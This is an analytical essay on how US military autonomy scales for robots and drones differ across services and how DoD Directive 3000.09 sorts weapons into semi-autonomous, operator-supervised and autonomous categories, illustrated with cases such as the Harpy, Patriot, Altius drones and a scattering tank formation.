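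The argument's one weak premise is that the committee's categories have an order. The committee called them "types" and never said that a supervised system is more autonomous than a scripted one. A reader could reasonably treat them as three unordered kinds of machine, like boats, trucks and aircraft, and on that reading the primary definitions do not establish a reversal.

The Navy's 2007 plan did rank its grades, from crawl to walk to run. That ranking and the Army scale both place the PackBot below the undersea vehicle, but they disagree on the order of the undersea vehicle and the patrol boat. The Navy planners measured autonomy by contact with the operator, so a vehicle that never makes contact is as autonomous as possible and ranks above a patrol boat that must ask permission before pursuing a target. The Army scale puts the patrol boat ahead, at roughly 5 to the undersea vehicle's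 3. The Navy plan covered only surface boats, but a boat following a preset route in radio silence would likewise rank above the patrol boat on the Navy scale and below it on the Army scale.

However, the planners also defined an autonomous boat as one that makes its own decisions from launch to recovery. A boat that only follows waypoints makes hardly any decisions, and the planners warned that programming before launch would not be enough for some changing missions. The order therefore reverses if autonomy means independence from the operator, but probably does not if it means making decisions, and the plan supports both readings.

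Naval experts have used the first reading. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's panel reported in 2012 that the highest autonomy it had seen was in undersea vehicles such as ocean gliders, which it attributed to their limited ability to communicate. But the panel also called a machine automated if it follows a script and someone else makes its choices, so it might have put a purely preset vehicle near the bottom.

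A simpler argument doesn't need the Navy types to be in any order. The PackBot, the patrol boat and the ground team are all supervised, but their Army levels are roughly 1, 5 and 8, so knowing only that a machine is supervised doesn't tell you its level. That could just mean that the Navy scale is coarser. If so, an Army level would always give you the Navy type, just as a length in centimetres always gives you the length to the nearest metre.

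The undersea vehicle is at level 3, and so is a ground robot that follows a planned path with an operator's help, but the first is scripted and the second is supervised. So conversion fails in both directions, whatever order the types are in. Level 3 fits the undersea vehicle better than the levels on either side, because level 2 is remote control and level 4 requires a vehicle that adjusts its plan to its surroundings.

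An officer could avoid this problem by asking whether the vehicle has a link, who interprets its sensor data and what happens when something blocks its path. But the officer would then be grading the vehicle from scratch, and the original grade would be almost useless.

### Why water and land led to different measures

Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submerged vehicle has to communicate by sound. In 2005 the National Research Council put the reliable rate in the open ocean at 2 to 3 kilobits per second over 10 kilometres. At that rate a one-megabyte sonar picture, or 8 million bits, would take 44 to 67 minutes to send. In shallow water, where sound bounces off the surface and the bottom, even 2 kilobits per second was possible only in very special circumstances. A vehicle can come up to use radio and GPS, but doing so may reveal its position.

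An operator cannot steer a vehicle through rocks over a connection like that, so people have to supply their judgement before the mission, as a plan, or afterwards. Knifefish, a mine-hunting vehicle that the Naval Research Advisory Committee described in 2012, relied on both. It mapped the seabed and recorded objects that looked like mines, then returned to its ship, where people used the data to decide which were mines. It makes sense for a navy that works this way to ask where the judgement comes from.

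Long missions account for only part of the difficulty, because the lack of a link is a problem on short missions too. Gliders can stay out for long periods, and in 2003 researchers used several undersea vehicles in a two-week survey of Monterey Bay in California. But the Navy's portable version of REMUS ran for only about six hours at four knots.

Boats on the surface can use radio, which the U.S. Navy's planners called a "luxury". They thought an early robot boat might need less sophisticated autonomy than other uncrewed vehicles, since a person could stay in contact. This helps explain why the Navy ended up with two schemes. The 2005 committee had to cover vehicles with and without a link, while the boat planners could assume a link and grade a boat by how little it used one.

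On land, the difficulty was crossing the terrain. *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)* reports that in Army experiments, robots could cross country at only a quarter of the speed of crewed vehicles. In a 2004 desert race funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, no vehicle completed more than 8 miles of the 142-mile course. A National Academies committee reported in 2002 that Army research had concentrated on getting a vehicle from point A to point B, because everyone agreed that an autonomous ground vehicle that couldn't do this would be unacceptable. Soldiers were usually near enough to help a stuck robot, so engineers could assume an operator was available and measure how well the robot drove.

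The assumption that a ground robot will stay in contact with its operator is less safe now. SOF News' *Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)* reports that most ground robots are still remotely controlled or semi-autonomous, and that vulnerable communications remain a major constraint. Jamming can leave a ground robot as isolated as an undersea vehicle. If that happens, a soldier cannot tell from an Army level based on driving what the robot will do.

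### Robots on the same beach

An engineer from either service might reply that the scales never had to match, because one was for a family of Army vehicles and the others were for naval planning. A manager choosing between two ground robots needs a scale that separates robots that drive well from those that drive badly, and does not need to compare them with a submarine. This is a fair defence of the people who wrote the scales, and it explains why each scale suited its own engineers.

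But the equipment overlapped even then. National Academies' *Unmanned Ground Vehicles* notes that naval uses for ground robots "overlap significantly with Army applications". The PackBot was on the Naval Research Advisory Committee's list of naval programmes in 2012, so either service could grade the same robot. Some officials already wanted the grades to agree. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, came out of a working group that wanted agencies to aim for a consistent approach. The group's drafting committee included Army, Navy and Air Force staff, and its first client was the Army's Future Combat Systems.

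The overlap matters most on a coast. National Academies' *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001) describes how defenders may put mines and obstacles both in the surf and on the sand where landing craft arrive. Joint doctrine divides the work of clearing them at a line on the beach. In a passage quoted in Marine Corps Association's *Return the Amphibious Advantage to the Offense*, the commander of the amphibious task force is responsible for mines on the seaward side, and the commander of the landing force is responsible for mines and obstacles on the landward side. According to the article, the two commanders' views could clash in the "gray transition zone" between the two areas.

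The boundary has moved over time. In 2001, according to the National Academies, the Navy cleared mines up to the high-water mark, the Marines cleared the beach and its exits, and the two were still discussing who was responsible for the beach zone. The landing force is usually Marines, but Army divisions have also served in that role, as in Normandy in 1944. In a long campaign, the Navy has to supply the Army ashore. The Army's new autonomy command is developing units for both watercraft and breaching, so Army robots may soon work on either side of the boundary.

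The Navy has been developing crawlers, which are small tracked robots, for the surf zone since at least 2005. Suppose it sends one along preset lanes in the surf while Army engineers work towards it from inland with their own robot. The crawler has no communications link under water, and it cannot plan a way around anything not in its instructions. An Army engineer needs to know how close soldiers can safely get to it.

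Suppose also that the engineer gets only a Navy grade and tries to convert it by matching the ends of the scales. If the grade comes from the 2007 plan and reflects how little contact the crawler has with its operator, the crawler is "autonomous". That is the top grade, so it becomes level 10 on the Army ladder, and the engineer would expect a robot that plans its own actions with data from the whole battlefield, including the positions of friendly troops. If the grade comes from the 2005 types, the crawler is "scripted". That is the first type, so it becomes level 1, or remote control, and the engineer would expect an operator who can steer the crawler away. An engineer who graded the crawler directly would put it at about level 3, but would still need to find out whether anyone could stop it.

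## Why does the defence world keep producing new autonomy scales?

An engineer who cannot convert a Navy grade into an Army one may well decide that a better scale is needed. Between 2002 and 2004 alone, five groups produced new scales: the Army Science Board, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, a team at NASA, and an industry group that advised NATO.

Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for policymakers, trace much of the work on new scales to defence leaders who had set goals for making their machines more autonomous and wanted to know whether their programmes were meeting them. With a numbered scale, a manager can report that a drone has moved from level 2 to level 4, and a general can follow the progress without reading any code. But each programme was trying to improve something different.

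### The Air Force's eleven levels

Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory set out his scale in the 2002 paper *Metrics, Schmetrics! How the Heck Do You Determine a UAV's Autonomy Anyway?* (A UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone.) The table groups his levels, which run from 0 to 10.

| Level | Clough's name for it | What the aircraft can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Sends its readings to a pilot, who flies it |
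| 1–2 | Preplanned mission, then changeable mission | Follows a stored plan, and at level 2 can change plans if the mission or its own condition changes |
| 3–4 | Robust response to faults, then adaptation to them | Compensates for most failures, and at level 4 replans its own path |
| 5–6 | Coordination, then cooperation, between vehicles | Avoids collisions and works in a group, at level 6 possibly within 100 yards of other aircraft |
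| 7–9 | Battlespace knowledge, cognizance and swarm cognizance | Predicts what the enemy will do, while its group pursues goals with little or no supervision |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Does its job with little guidance |

The lower levels distinguish drones by how they handle lost link, the loss of communication between a robot and its operator. A level 0 drone has no fallback, while a level 1 drone has a plan for aborting its mission. Higher levels are not necessarily safer. Williams and Scharre point out that a level 7 drone, which acts on predictions about the battle, might attack a friendly position if a prediction is wrong.

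Clough also described each level under four headings: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. These are the steps of the "OODA loop", a model of decision-making by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The headings make the scale more informative, but a machine can be at different levels under different headings. The Harpy, the Israeli weapon that searches for radars by itself, is an example. Clough listed choosing targets of opportunity as a level 8 ability. But under "acting", levels 5 to 9 describe what a group achieves, so a Harpy that hunts alone would get no higher than level 4 there.

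Clough's scale has eleven levels under four headings, so a system could rate a 4 under one heading and an 8 under another. Williams and Scharre consider it unclear how to choose an overall grade in such cases. The four headings allow 11⁴, or 14,641, different profiles, but the scale has only eleven grades to describe them.

### Shorter scales

Other groups used fewer levels. Besides the Navy's two planning schemes, its research arm, the Office of Naval Research, had a scale with six levels. The levels run from "human operated" through "human assisted", "human delegated", "human supervised" and "mixed initiative" to "fully autonomous". An anti-skid brake is "human assisted" because it improves on what the driver does but cannot act without the driver. At the "mixed initiative" level, either the person or the machine can start an action.

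In 2004, the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, which gives the alliance the views of defence companies, defined four levels of autonomy by what determines a machine's behaviour: an operator's input, a fixed program, a fixed set of rules for reaching a goal, or rules that the machine can change by learning. Clough's levels do not treat learning separately. The group judged that nearly all drones of the time belonged on its two lowest levels.

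The Pentagon's 2011 *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, an investment plan for air, land and sea robots, also had four levels: human operated, human delegated, human supervised and fully autonomous. All four names are on the Office of Naval Research's list, so the planners seem to have shortened an existing scale. Even at the top level, people would set the machine's goals and could step in during an emergency, though perhaps after a long delay.

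A short list suits a plan that has to cover every kind of robot, but the roadmap combined two ideas of autonomy. Its levels rank robots by the human's part in the work, while its definitions, as Grabowski and Rajkowski quote them, exclude machines that only follow a program. An undersea vehicle on a preset route would therefore seem to rank near the top without counting as autonomous.

### ALFUS and its three axes

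ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) was the most ambitious attempt to replace all these scales. By 2003 the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Science Board, the Army Maneuver Support Center, a Pentagon joint programme office and NIST had each described levels of autonomy, and NASA had begun to do the same. On 18 July 2003 NIST hosted a workshop where people from more than 20 civilian and military organisations explained what they needed to measure. They formed a working group to agree on common terms and metrics.

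The group chose Future Combat Systems as its first client because the programme had the Pentagon's largest collection of robots due to become more autonomous, and because its engineers by then needed definitions to write requirements.

NIST uses a washing machine to explain why the group wanted more than a single scale. A washing machine needs no help during a cycle, so a scale that counts only human involvement would rank it highly, even though it does an easy job inside a drum. The group therefore graded robots on three axes, each with its own set of metrics.

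Mission complexity covers what the robot has to do. A mission scores higher if it breaks down into many subtasks, involves several vehicles, or requires new plans along the way.

Environmental complexity covers the surroundings, including terrain, weather, traffic and jamming. The group first called this axis "environmental difficulty", but decided "difficulty" was too subjective. One proposed metric divides the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would work. In the middle of a flat field every move works, so the ratio is 1. If a robot has ten possible moves and only two work, the ratio is 5. If no move works, the complexity is infinite. The group recognised that a railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through, so it proposed a separate rating for how much clearance the robot has.

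Human independence is closest to what most people mean by autonomy. Its metrics include the share of the mission during which operators intervene, the share of the plan that people wrote in advance, the operator's workload, and the kind of instruction a person gives. Assigning a whole mission leaves more to the robot than setting its route.

### A worked score

To grade a robot, engineers split its mission into tasks and subtasks. They score the smallest subtasks on each metric and average the scores, weighted by importance. They then average the subtask scores to get a score for each task, and continue up to the mission as a whole.

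NIST's example is a robot that scouts a route. One of its subtasks is to move to a standoff position, a place at a safe distance. The subtask scores 6 on one metric of mission complexity, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 15.6 ÷ 2 = 7.8

The arithmetic is correct, but the method is odd. It divides by the number of metrics, 2, whereas an ordinary weighted average would divide by the total weight, 2.2, for a score of about 7.1. With NIST's method, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get (10 + 12) ÷ 2 = 11, on a scale that ends at 10. In the same document, NIST tells users to use only weights of 0 and 1 until the group has worked out better rules. With both weights set to 1, the score would be 7.

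The example was only a sketch of a software tool, and the group listed the choice of weights as work still to be done. Still, the same two scores can produce 7, 7.1 or 7.8, depending on the formula. If a contract required 7.5, whether the robot passed would depend on which formula was used.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. A robot that scores 8 for tactics and 2 for perception averages 5, but it can hardly use its tactics if it cannot tell what is around it. NIST recommends using the lower score in a case like this, so someone has to decide which abilities depend on which.

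Adding the three axes together causes more trouble. NIST gives three possible designs with the same total:

| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The robot in the middle row does a simple job mostly by itself. The one in the bottom row can handle a complicated mission, but only in easy surroundings, so it would be a poor choice for a ruined city. The working group generally thought that a single number oversimplifies, and it preferred to keep the three scores separate. Separate scores describe a robot more accurately, but they don't provide the simple ranking that managers had wanted from a scale.

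### Why ALFUS did not end the disagreement

The group held 17 workshops between July 2003 and August 2007. At the sixteenth, it decided to publish what it had as a first version and keep working. Some of the open problems were about measurement, such as how to tell a medium workload from a high one. The harder ones were about what the scale should measure. If an ant and a robot both act without human help, do they have the same level of autonomy? Should a large vehicle score higher than a small one because it can cross a wide ditch, or lower because it cannot cross a narrow bridge? Does a mission become less complex when a person helps with it? Better instruments would probably not resolve these disagreements.

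Huang, Messina and colleagues wrote in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that definitions and measures of autonomy "must encompass many dimensions and serve many audiences". ALFUS was meant to do this with summary levels for people who write requirements and detailed metrics for people who build and test robots. Each programme could define its own summary levels, and NIST offered one sample set with eight levels and another with eleven.

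Future Combat Systems, the first client of ALFUS, took up the offer. The programme had presented a ten-level scale in 2003. Although ALFUS was meant to reconcile existing scales, the programme's contractors now drew up another, with five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. NIST considered these levels consistent with ALFUS, and in a sense they were, since they fit along its axis for human independence.

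ALFUS had more success with its terminology than with its numbers. By the end of 2007, published standards for rescue robots and undersea vehicles had adopted or cited its terms, as had a Pentagon safety guide. People can accept a definition of "waypoint" without giving up anything they care about, but weights are harder to agree on because they determine whose robot looks better. Participation was voluntary, so the group could not force anyone to accept a set of weights. It probably lost influence when the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009.

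### A definition that kept moving

While these groups refined their levels, the meaning of autonomy was changing. Grabowski and Rajkowski surveyed official thinking in 2013 for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They reviewed more than 100 plans, roadmaps and other documents from the Pentagon, the services and other federal agencies. Fewer than half discussed uncrewed systems and autonomy specifically, and only 14 dealt with autonomy in depth. Some of the rest were general strategies that didn't need to define autonomy, but Grabowski and Rajkowski still found agencies setting expectations for it before they had a clear idea of what it was.

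In 2009 the emphasis was on hardware. An Army white paper defined the term "robot", and that year's Pentagon roadmap mostly described vehicles. In 2010 the Air Force's *Technology Horizons* did not define autonomy but named two signs of it, complex decision-making and adapting to changing surroundings. In 2011 the Pentagon made autonomy one of its seven priorities for science and technology, and its new roadmap separated self-directed machines from preprogrammed ones. A Pentagon research initiative went further in 2012, counting a system as autonomous only if it could cope with situations its designers had not anticipated and could adapt or learn.

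A drone that follows GPS waypoints is automatic under the definitions of 2011 and the research initiative of 2012. But that same year, another group of Pentagon advisers listed waypoint navigation among the "proven autonomous capabilities" that the services were not using enough.

### The case for giving up on levels

Those advisers belonged to the Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, is the strongest official attack on autonomy scales. A task force reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and concluded that the department should abandon levels altogether. The services, and even separate groups within one service, had invested heavily in definitions, which the task force called "a waste of both time and money". It gave no figure for the cost, and its more interesting arguments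 are about how levels affect design.

The run of new scales began when planners misread Thomas Sheridan's scale. It describes how a person and a computer share the work at a given moment, but planners treated it as a development plan, as if engineers should start at the bottom level and build towards the top. The levels are not in order of technical difficulty. A land mine is already at level 10, while a computer that gives a commander good advice is at a much lower level and may take years to build.

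The task force also objected to giving a whole vehicle one autonomy level. Many functions run at once during a mission. People may delegate some to the computer and keep others, and this division may change from moment to moment. For example, a drone can fly itself while one person points its camera and another decides whether to shoot.

The task force also argued that levels make engineers concentrate on the computer and neglect the people who work with it. If a milestone requires a certain computer function, a team can meet it without building the displays that show an operator what the machine is doing. The task force said this leads to "brittle" designs, which work well in expected conditions and badly outside them. The services then need extra people to make up for the shortcomings, which defeats one of the main purposes of automation.

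This is plausible, but the task force did not show that levels were to blame. It reported elsewhere that the services had rushed robots into Iraq and Afghanistan with too little training, support and planning, which could also explain the need for extra staff. The task force did not compare programmes that designed to a level with programmes that did not, which would have been a better test.

Finally, the task force thought that a scale with "fully autonomous" at the top encourages fear of machines that nobody controls. It insisted that humans supervise every system to some degree, so no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. This stretches the meaning of "supervise". People decide where and when to launch a Harpy, and engineers limit what it can attack, but nobody supervises its choice of which radar to attack.

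### Who does what, and when

In place of levels, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers look at a system in three ways.

They would begin with the people involved at each level of command. An operator handles a vehicle's movement and sensors. A team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for things to go wrong. At each level, designers decide which jobs to give to software, which to a person and which to share.

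They would then do the same for each phase of the mission. Before a flight, software might propose a route and a team leader might approve it. During the flight, software might follow the route and warn the leader when the plan no longer fits the situation. At the end, it might land the drone and sort the images. A single grade for the mission would not show that the person with the most work in one phase may have little to do in another.

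The last step is to look for side effects, which the task force grouped into five trade-offs. One is between doing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises. A route planner tuned for familiar terrain may give excellent routes there and poor ones elsewhere. Another is between following a plan efficiently and checking whether it still makes sense. Software that rarely checks saves computing time but can keep following the wrong plan. The other three are between central and distributed control, local and wider views of the situation, and short-term and long-term goals.

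This approach avoids many of the problems with ladders. Nobody has to combine the Harpy's flying and its target selection into one number, for example. But it takes more work, and it produces no score that a manager could put in a progress report. It also needed a definition of autonomy. For its own purposes, the task force counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which makes a thermostat autonomous at controlling temperature. That may be harmless, since the definition forces people to name the capability, but it shows how hard it is to discuss autonomy without first defining it.

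People kept writing scales and looking for definitions despite this advice. Ilachinski's *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017), a study for the research organisation CNA, found that autonomy still had no universally accepted definition and no agreed classification. Some schemes focused on a machine's decisions, and others on how it gathers information and forms options. Ilachinski called the lack of a common language a major impediment to developing autonomous weapons, which is nearly the opposite of the Defense Science Board's conclusion.

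Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, a column for helicopter engineers, noted that aviation had several competing scales, including ALFUS, but thought a consensus on the definition was emerging. The Air Force has had Clough's eleven levels since 2002, yet Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Air Force planners were working on a framework for autonomy and that her institute's own was further along. She said the Pentagon's existing categories sort drones by size, weight and altitude.

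### Tasks, purchasing, technology and marketing

Much of what is in each scale reflects the task it was written for. Clough's upper levels are about aircraft working in groups, while an Army scale for Future Combat Systems is mostly about driving. The NASA team wanted to know how much of a crewed spacecraft's work to give to its computers, so it wrote eight levels for each of Boyd's four steps. But differences between tasks alone would produce about one scale for each kind of machine, and the Army had at least three that covered ground robots: the Science Board's eleven levels and the two from Future Combat Systems.

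Purchasing explains the number of scales better, and the timing supports this. Ilachinski dates the military's serious interest in uncrewed vehicles to the attacks of September 2001. The Pentagon had 163 uncrewed aircraft in 2003 and close to 11,000 in 2013. The burst of new scales from 2002 to 2004 came as this growth began, when programme offices needed requirements and milestones. An office that writes its own scale can measure what it has promised to deliver. If it borrows one, it may have to report on abilities it never meant to build, and it gains little from being comparable with a programme in another service.

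Changing technology cannot account for that burst, since robots did not change enough in three years to need five new scales. It does help explain the shifting definitions of 2009 to 2012, and it may matter more as machines learn. Ilachinski argues that testers would have to recertify a learning system periodically, because its behaviour depends on its experience. Its autonomy grade would need rechecking too, since a robot graded 4 on delivery might deserve a different grade a year later.

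There is little evidence that vendor marketing explains the new scales. Companies have a motive to choose flattering labels, and they helped write some of the scales. Boeing employees who worked on Future Combat Systems contributed to ALFUS, for example. But the NATO advisory group, which represented industry, put almost every drone then flying on its two lowest levels, which would be odd if it was trying to sell them. Marketing may have more influence now that, as Ilachinski notes, commercial companies produce most of the important advances in AI and robotics.

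Old scales also tend to survive because nobody has the job of retiring them. ALFUS was a voluntary effort, and the Defense Science Board could only advise. When Williams and Scharre surveyed the field for NATO in 2015, they reproduced the levels from Sheridan, Clough, the Office of Naval Research, NASA and the industry group, along with the three axes of ALFUS and the Defense Science Board's argument against having levels.

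## Where does US weapons policy draw the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous?

The Navy and the Army must follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), whereas they could ignore most of the scales written for them. The directive applies to every part of the Pentagon, including the services that buy weapons and the regional commands that use them. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, and the current version took effect on 25 January 2023.

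The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target and has no numbered levels, so a sailor and a soldier who both follow it should mean the same thing by "autonomous weapon". They can still disagree about how autonomous a robot is in most of its other tasks, because the directive covers only weapons and its glossary defines terms only for the directive's own purposes.

### What the directive leaves out

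The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, however they navigate. It therefore excludes the REMUS survey vehicle, an unarmed PackBot and a driverless supply truck, the kinds of machine that the Navy and Army scales grade so differently.

Even for an armed robot, the directive classifies only the weapon. Suppose a sailor steers a boat by remote control while its gun fires at incoming missiles without waiting for approval. The Navy's 2007 plan would probably grade the boat as manual, but under the directive it carries an autonomous weapon. If another boat planned its own route for a week but radioed for permission before every shot, its weapon would be semi-autonomous.

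The directive also excludes cyber weapons, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, and mines. A land mine, which is at the top of Sheridan's ladder, is therefore outside US policy on autonomous weapons. If the US Navy fielded a sea mine like the PMK-2, which releases a target-tracking torpedo, the weapon would be both a mine, which the directive excludes, and a guided munition that selects its own target, which the directive includes. The directive has no rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

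The directive also does not cover early research. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters the directive does not apply to science and technology work. A laboratory can therefore experiment with a weapon that picks its own targets before it needs approval from senior officials.

### The three categories

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can find and track possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in. The operator must still decide which target or group to attack.

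An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Tan treats this as a separate level between the other two, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three categories to a human in, on and out of the loop. In the directive, however, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. A Patriot battery in its wartime mode is therefore an autonomous weapon in US policy, even with a full crew supervising it.

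The directive has a separate clause for homing missiles that lock on after launch, like the one Scharre's fighter pilot fires. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. A missile fired at a lone warship in open sea easily meets this test, but the same missile probably doesn't if it is fired into a crowded strait, where its seeker might lock on to any of a dozen ships. The directive sets no minimum probability, so it is hard to say how crowded the strait has to be before the missile fails the test.

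### Human judgement and senior review

The directive requires every weapon it covers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The US government explained in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the word is deliberately flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A person can exercise judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. On this reading, a commander who sends a Harpy over an area that contains only enemy radars might satisfy the standard without knowing which radar it will hit.

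Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the directive sets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official saying in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Taken literally, this would forbid Patriot's wartime mode, which the directive allows. The 2023 policy and its definitions do not use the phrase "human in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that it did not appear anywhere in Pentagon policy before the 2023 revision either.

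Other requirements are more concrete. Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get more input from the operator. Its controls have to make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. All this applies to semi-autonomous weapons too.

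Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before a service fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon in both reviews. The under secretary for research must also approve it in the first, and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The table applies the rules to some examples.

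| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot defending a staffed base from incoming missiles | Operator-supervised | No |
| Supervised gun protecting a robot boat from attacking drones | Operator-supervised | No |
| Drone that finds enemy radars and jams them without damage | Autonomous | No |
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks while an operator watches | Operator-supervised | Yes |
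| Harpy, if a US service wanted to buy it | Autonomous | Yes |

Supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review only when they are used for defence and against equipment. A gun that selected and fired at approaching soldiers on its own would need the review, even with an operator ready to stop it. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, unless they also have a mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, although the Congressional Research Service loosely describes the review as applying to them.

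Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive, even with its review requirement, "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Tan thinks a natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That reading goes further than the text, which sets conditions for approval but does not list what officials have approved.

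It is hard to tell how much difference the review has made. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it. The exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted, or developers may have avoided designs that would need it. Lawfare gives some support to the second explanation, describing Pentagon leaders who took the review for a de facto barrier to building autonomous systems. The record since 2019 is less clear. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Horowitz declined to comment on any particular weapon.

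The Pentagon must report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It must also notify Congress if the deputy defense secretary waives the review for "urgent military need", an exception that Human Rights Watch considers a significant loophole.

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. But in October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that the department's AI weapons and projects do not always follow its AI guidelines closely, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

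### A tank formation that scatters

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends on what it means for an operator to select a target. This is fairly clear for a single tank, but for several tanks it depends on the term "specific target group", which the directive defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships.

Tan tests the term with an example. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to look for cover. Tan thinks it is uncertain whether the swarm is allowed to search for them one by one, even within the area the brigade sent it to search.

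If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to 10 kilometres from where the reconnaissance aircraft saw it by the time the swarm takes off 20 minutes later. That makes a circle of about 314 square kilometres, and it keeps growing while the swarm is in the air. If the brigade had launched after 10 minutes, the circle at take-off would have been about 79 square kilometres, because half the delay gives a quarter of the area. A larger area is more likely to contain other tanks that the commander never considered.

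The directive expressly rules out treating a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, as a group that an operator can select. This is clearer than Tan suggests, who infers from the repeated word "particular" that a group such as "any armored vehicle" might be too broad. If the drones can recognise only the model, then once the formation breaks up they are searching for a class of target that no operator could have selected as a group, and the swarm is working as an autonomous weapon.

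But suppose a reconnaissance drone has kept each tank in view since the commander's decision and sends the tanks' positions to the swarm. The swarm is then attacking the same tanks the commander selected, so it shouldn't matter that they are now far apart. On this reading, a target group can spread out as long as the weapon can still identify which tanks belong to it. If the weapon can't, the rule about the commander's intentions also suggests that it should stop or ask the operator. A swarm cut off by enemy jamming can't ask, so it can only stop.

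The directive doesn't fully resolve Tan's doubt, because it doesn't limit how far a group can spread or how long a selection lasts. A commander might select "those tanks, anywhere in this valley", and it isn't obvious whether naming the valley makes the group specific enough. Tan worries that if the swarm then broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible.

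### The same drone under different orders

Anduril, an American weapons company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones. With the company's Lattice software, the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks under one person's command. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop. But when the drone identifies a target, the operator makes the final decision, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Tan cites.

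A drone with these abilities could fall into any of the three categories:

- If it has to wait for the operator to approve each target, it is semi-autonomous.
- If it attacks unless the operator stops it, it is operator-supervised.
- If it flies into a jammed area and attacks whatever fits its instructions, it is autonomous with no supervision.

The airframe, camera and software could be identical in all three cases.

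US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator selects. A drone that could choose its own targets, but whose operators never let it, fits both definitions. Tan counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to act alone. This is sensible, but the policy's definition does not include the word "authorised".

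The rules for senior review rely on intention too. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review, while a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. The need for review can therefore depend on whether an autonomous ability that nobody uses counts as a mode. It probably doesn't if the manufacturer has locked the ability and the unit can't unlock it. If a soldier could turn it on from a menu, it would be much harder to argue that the mode doesn't exist. A Pentagon working group advises developers on whether their systems need the review. Horowitz described it to DefenseScoop as a clearing house for such questions, but outsiders cannot see how it answers them.

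A weapon's category changes with its orders, but only senior officials can authorise some of those orders. A commander cannot simply order a semi-autonomous drone to start choosing its own targets, for example. The directive tells regional commanders to make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon beyond its exemption without specific approval.

A weapon that loses contact with its operator can still count as semi-autonomous. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Tan writes that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but that the drones could adjust their paths after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. Under the US definition, these drones were semi-autonomous if the operators chose a specific group, such as the bombers parked on one airfield.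 A drone that searched for any bomber it could find would not meet the definition.

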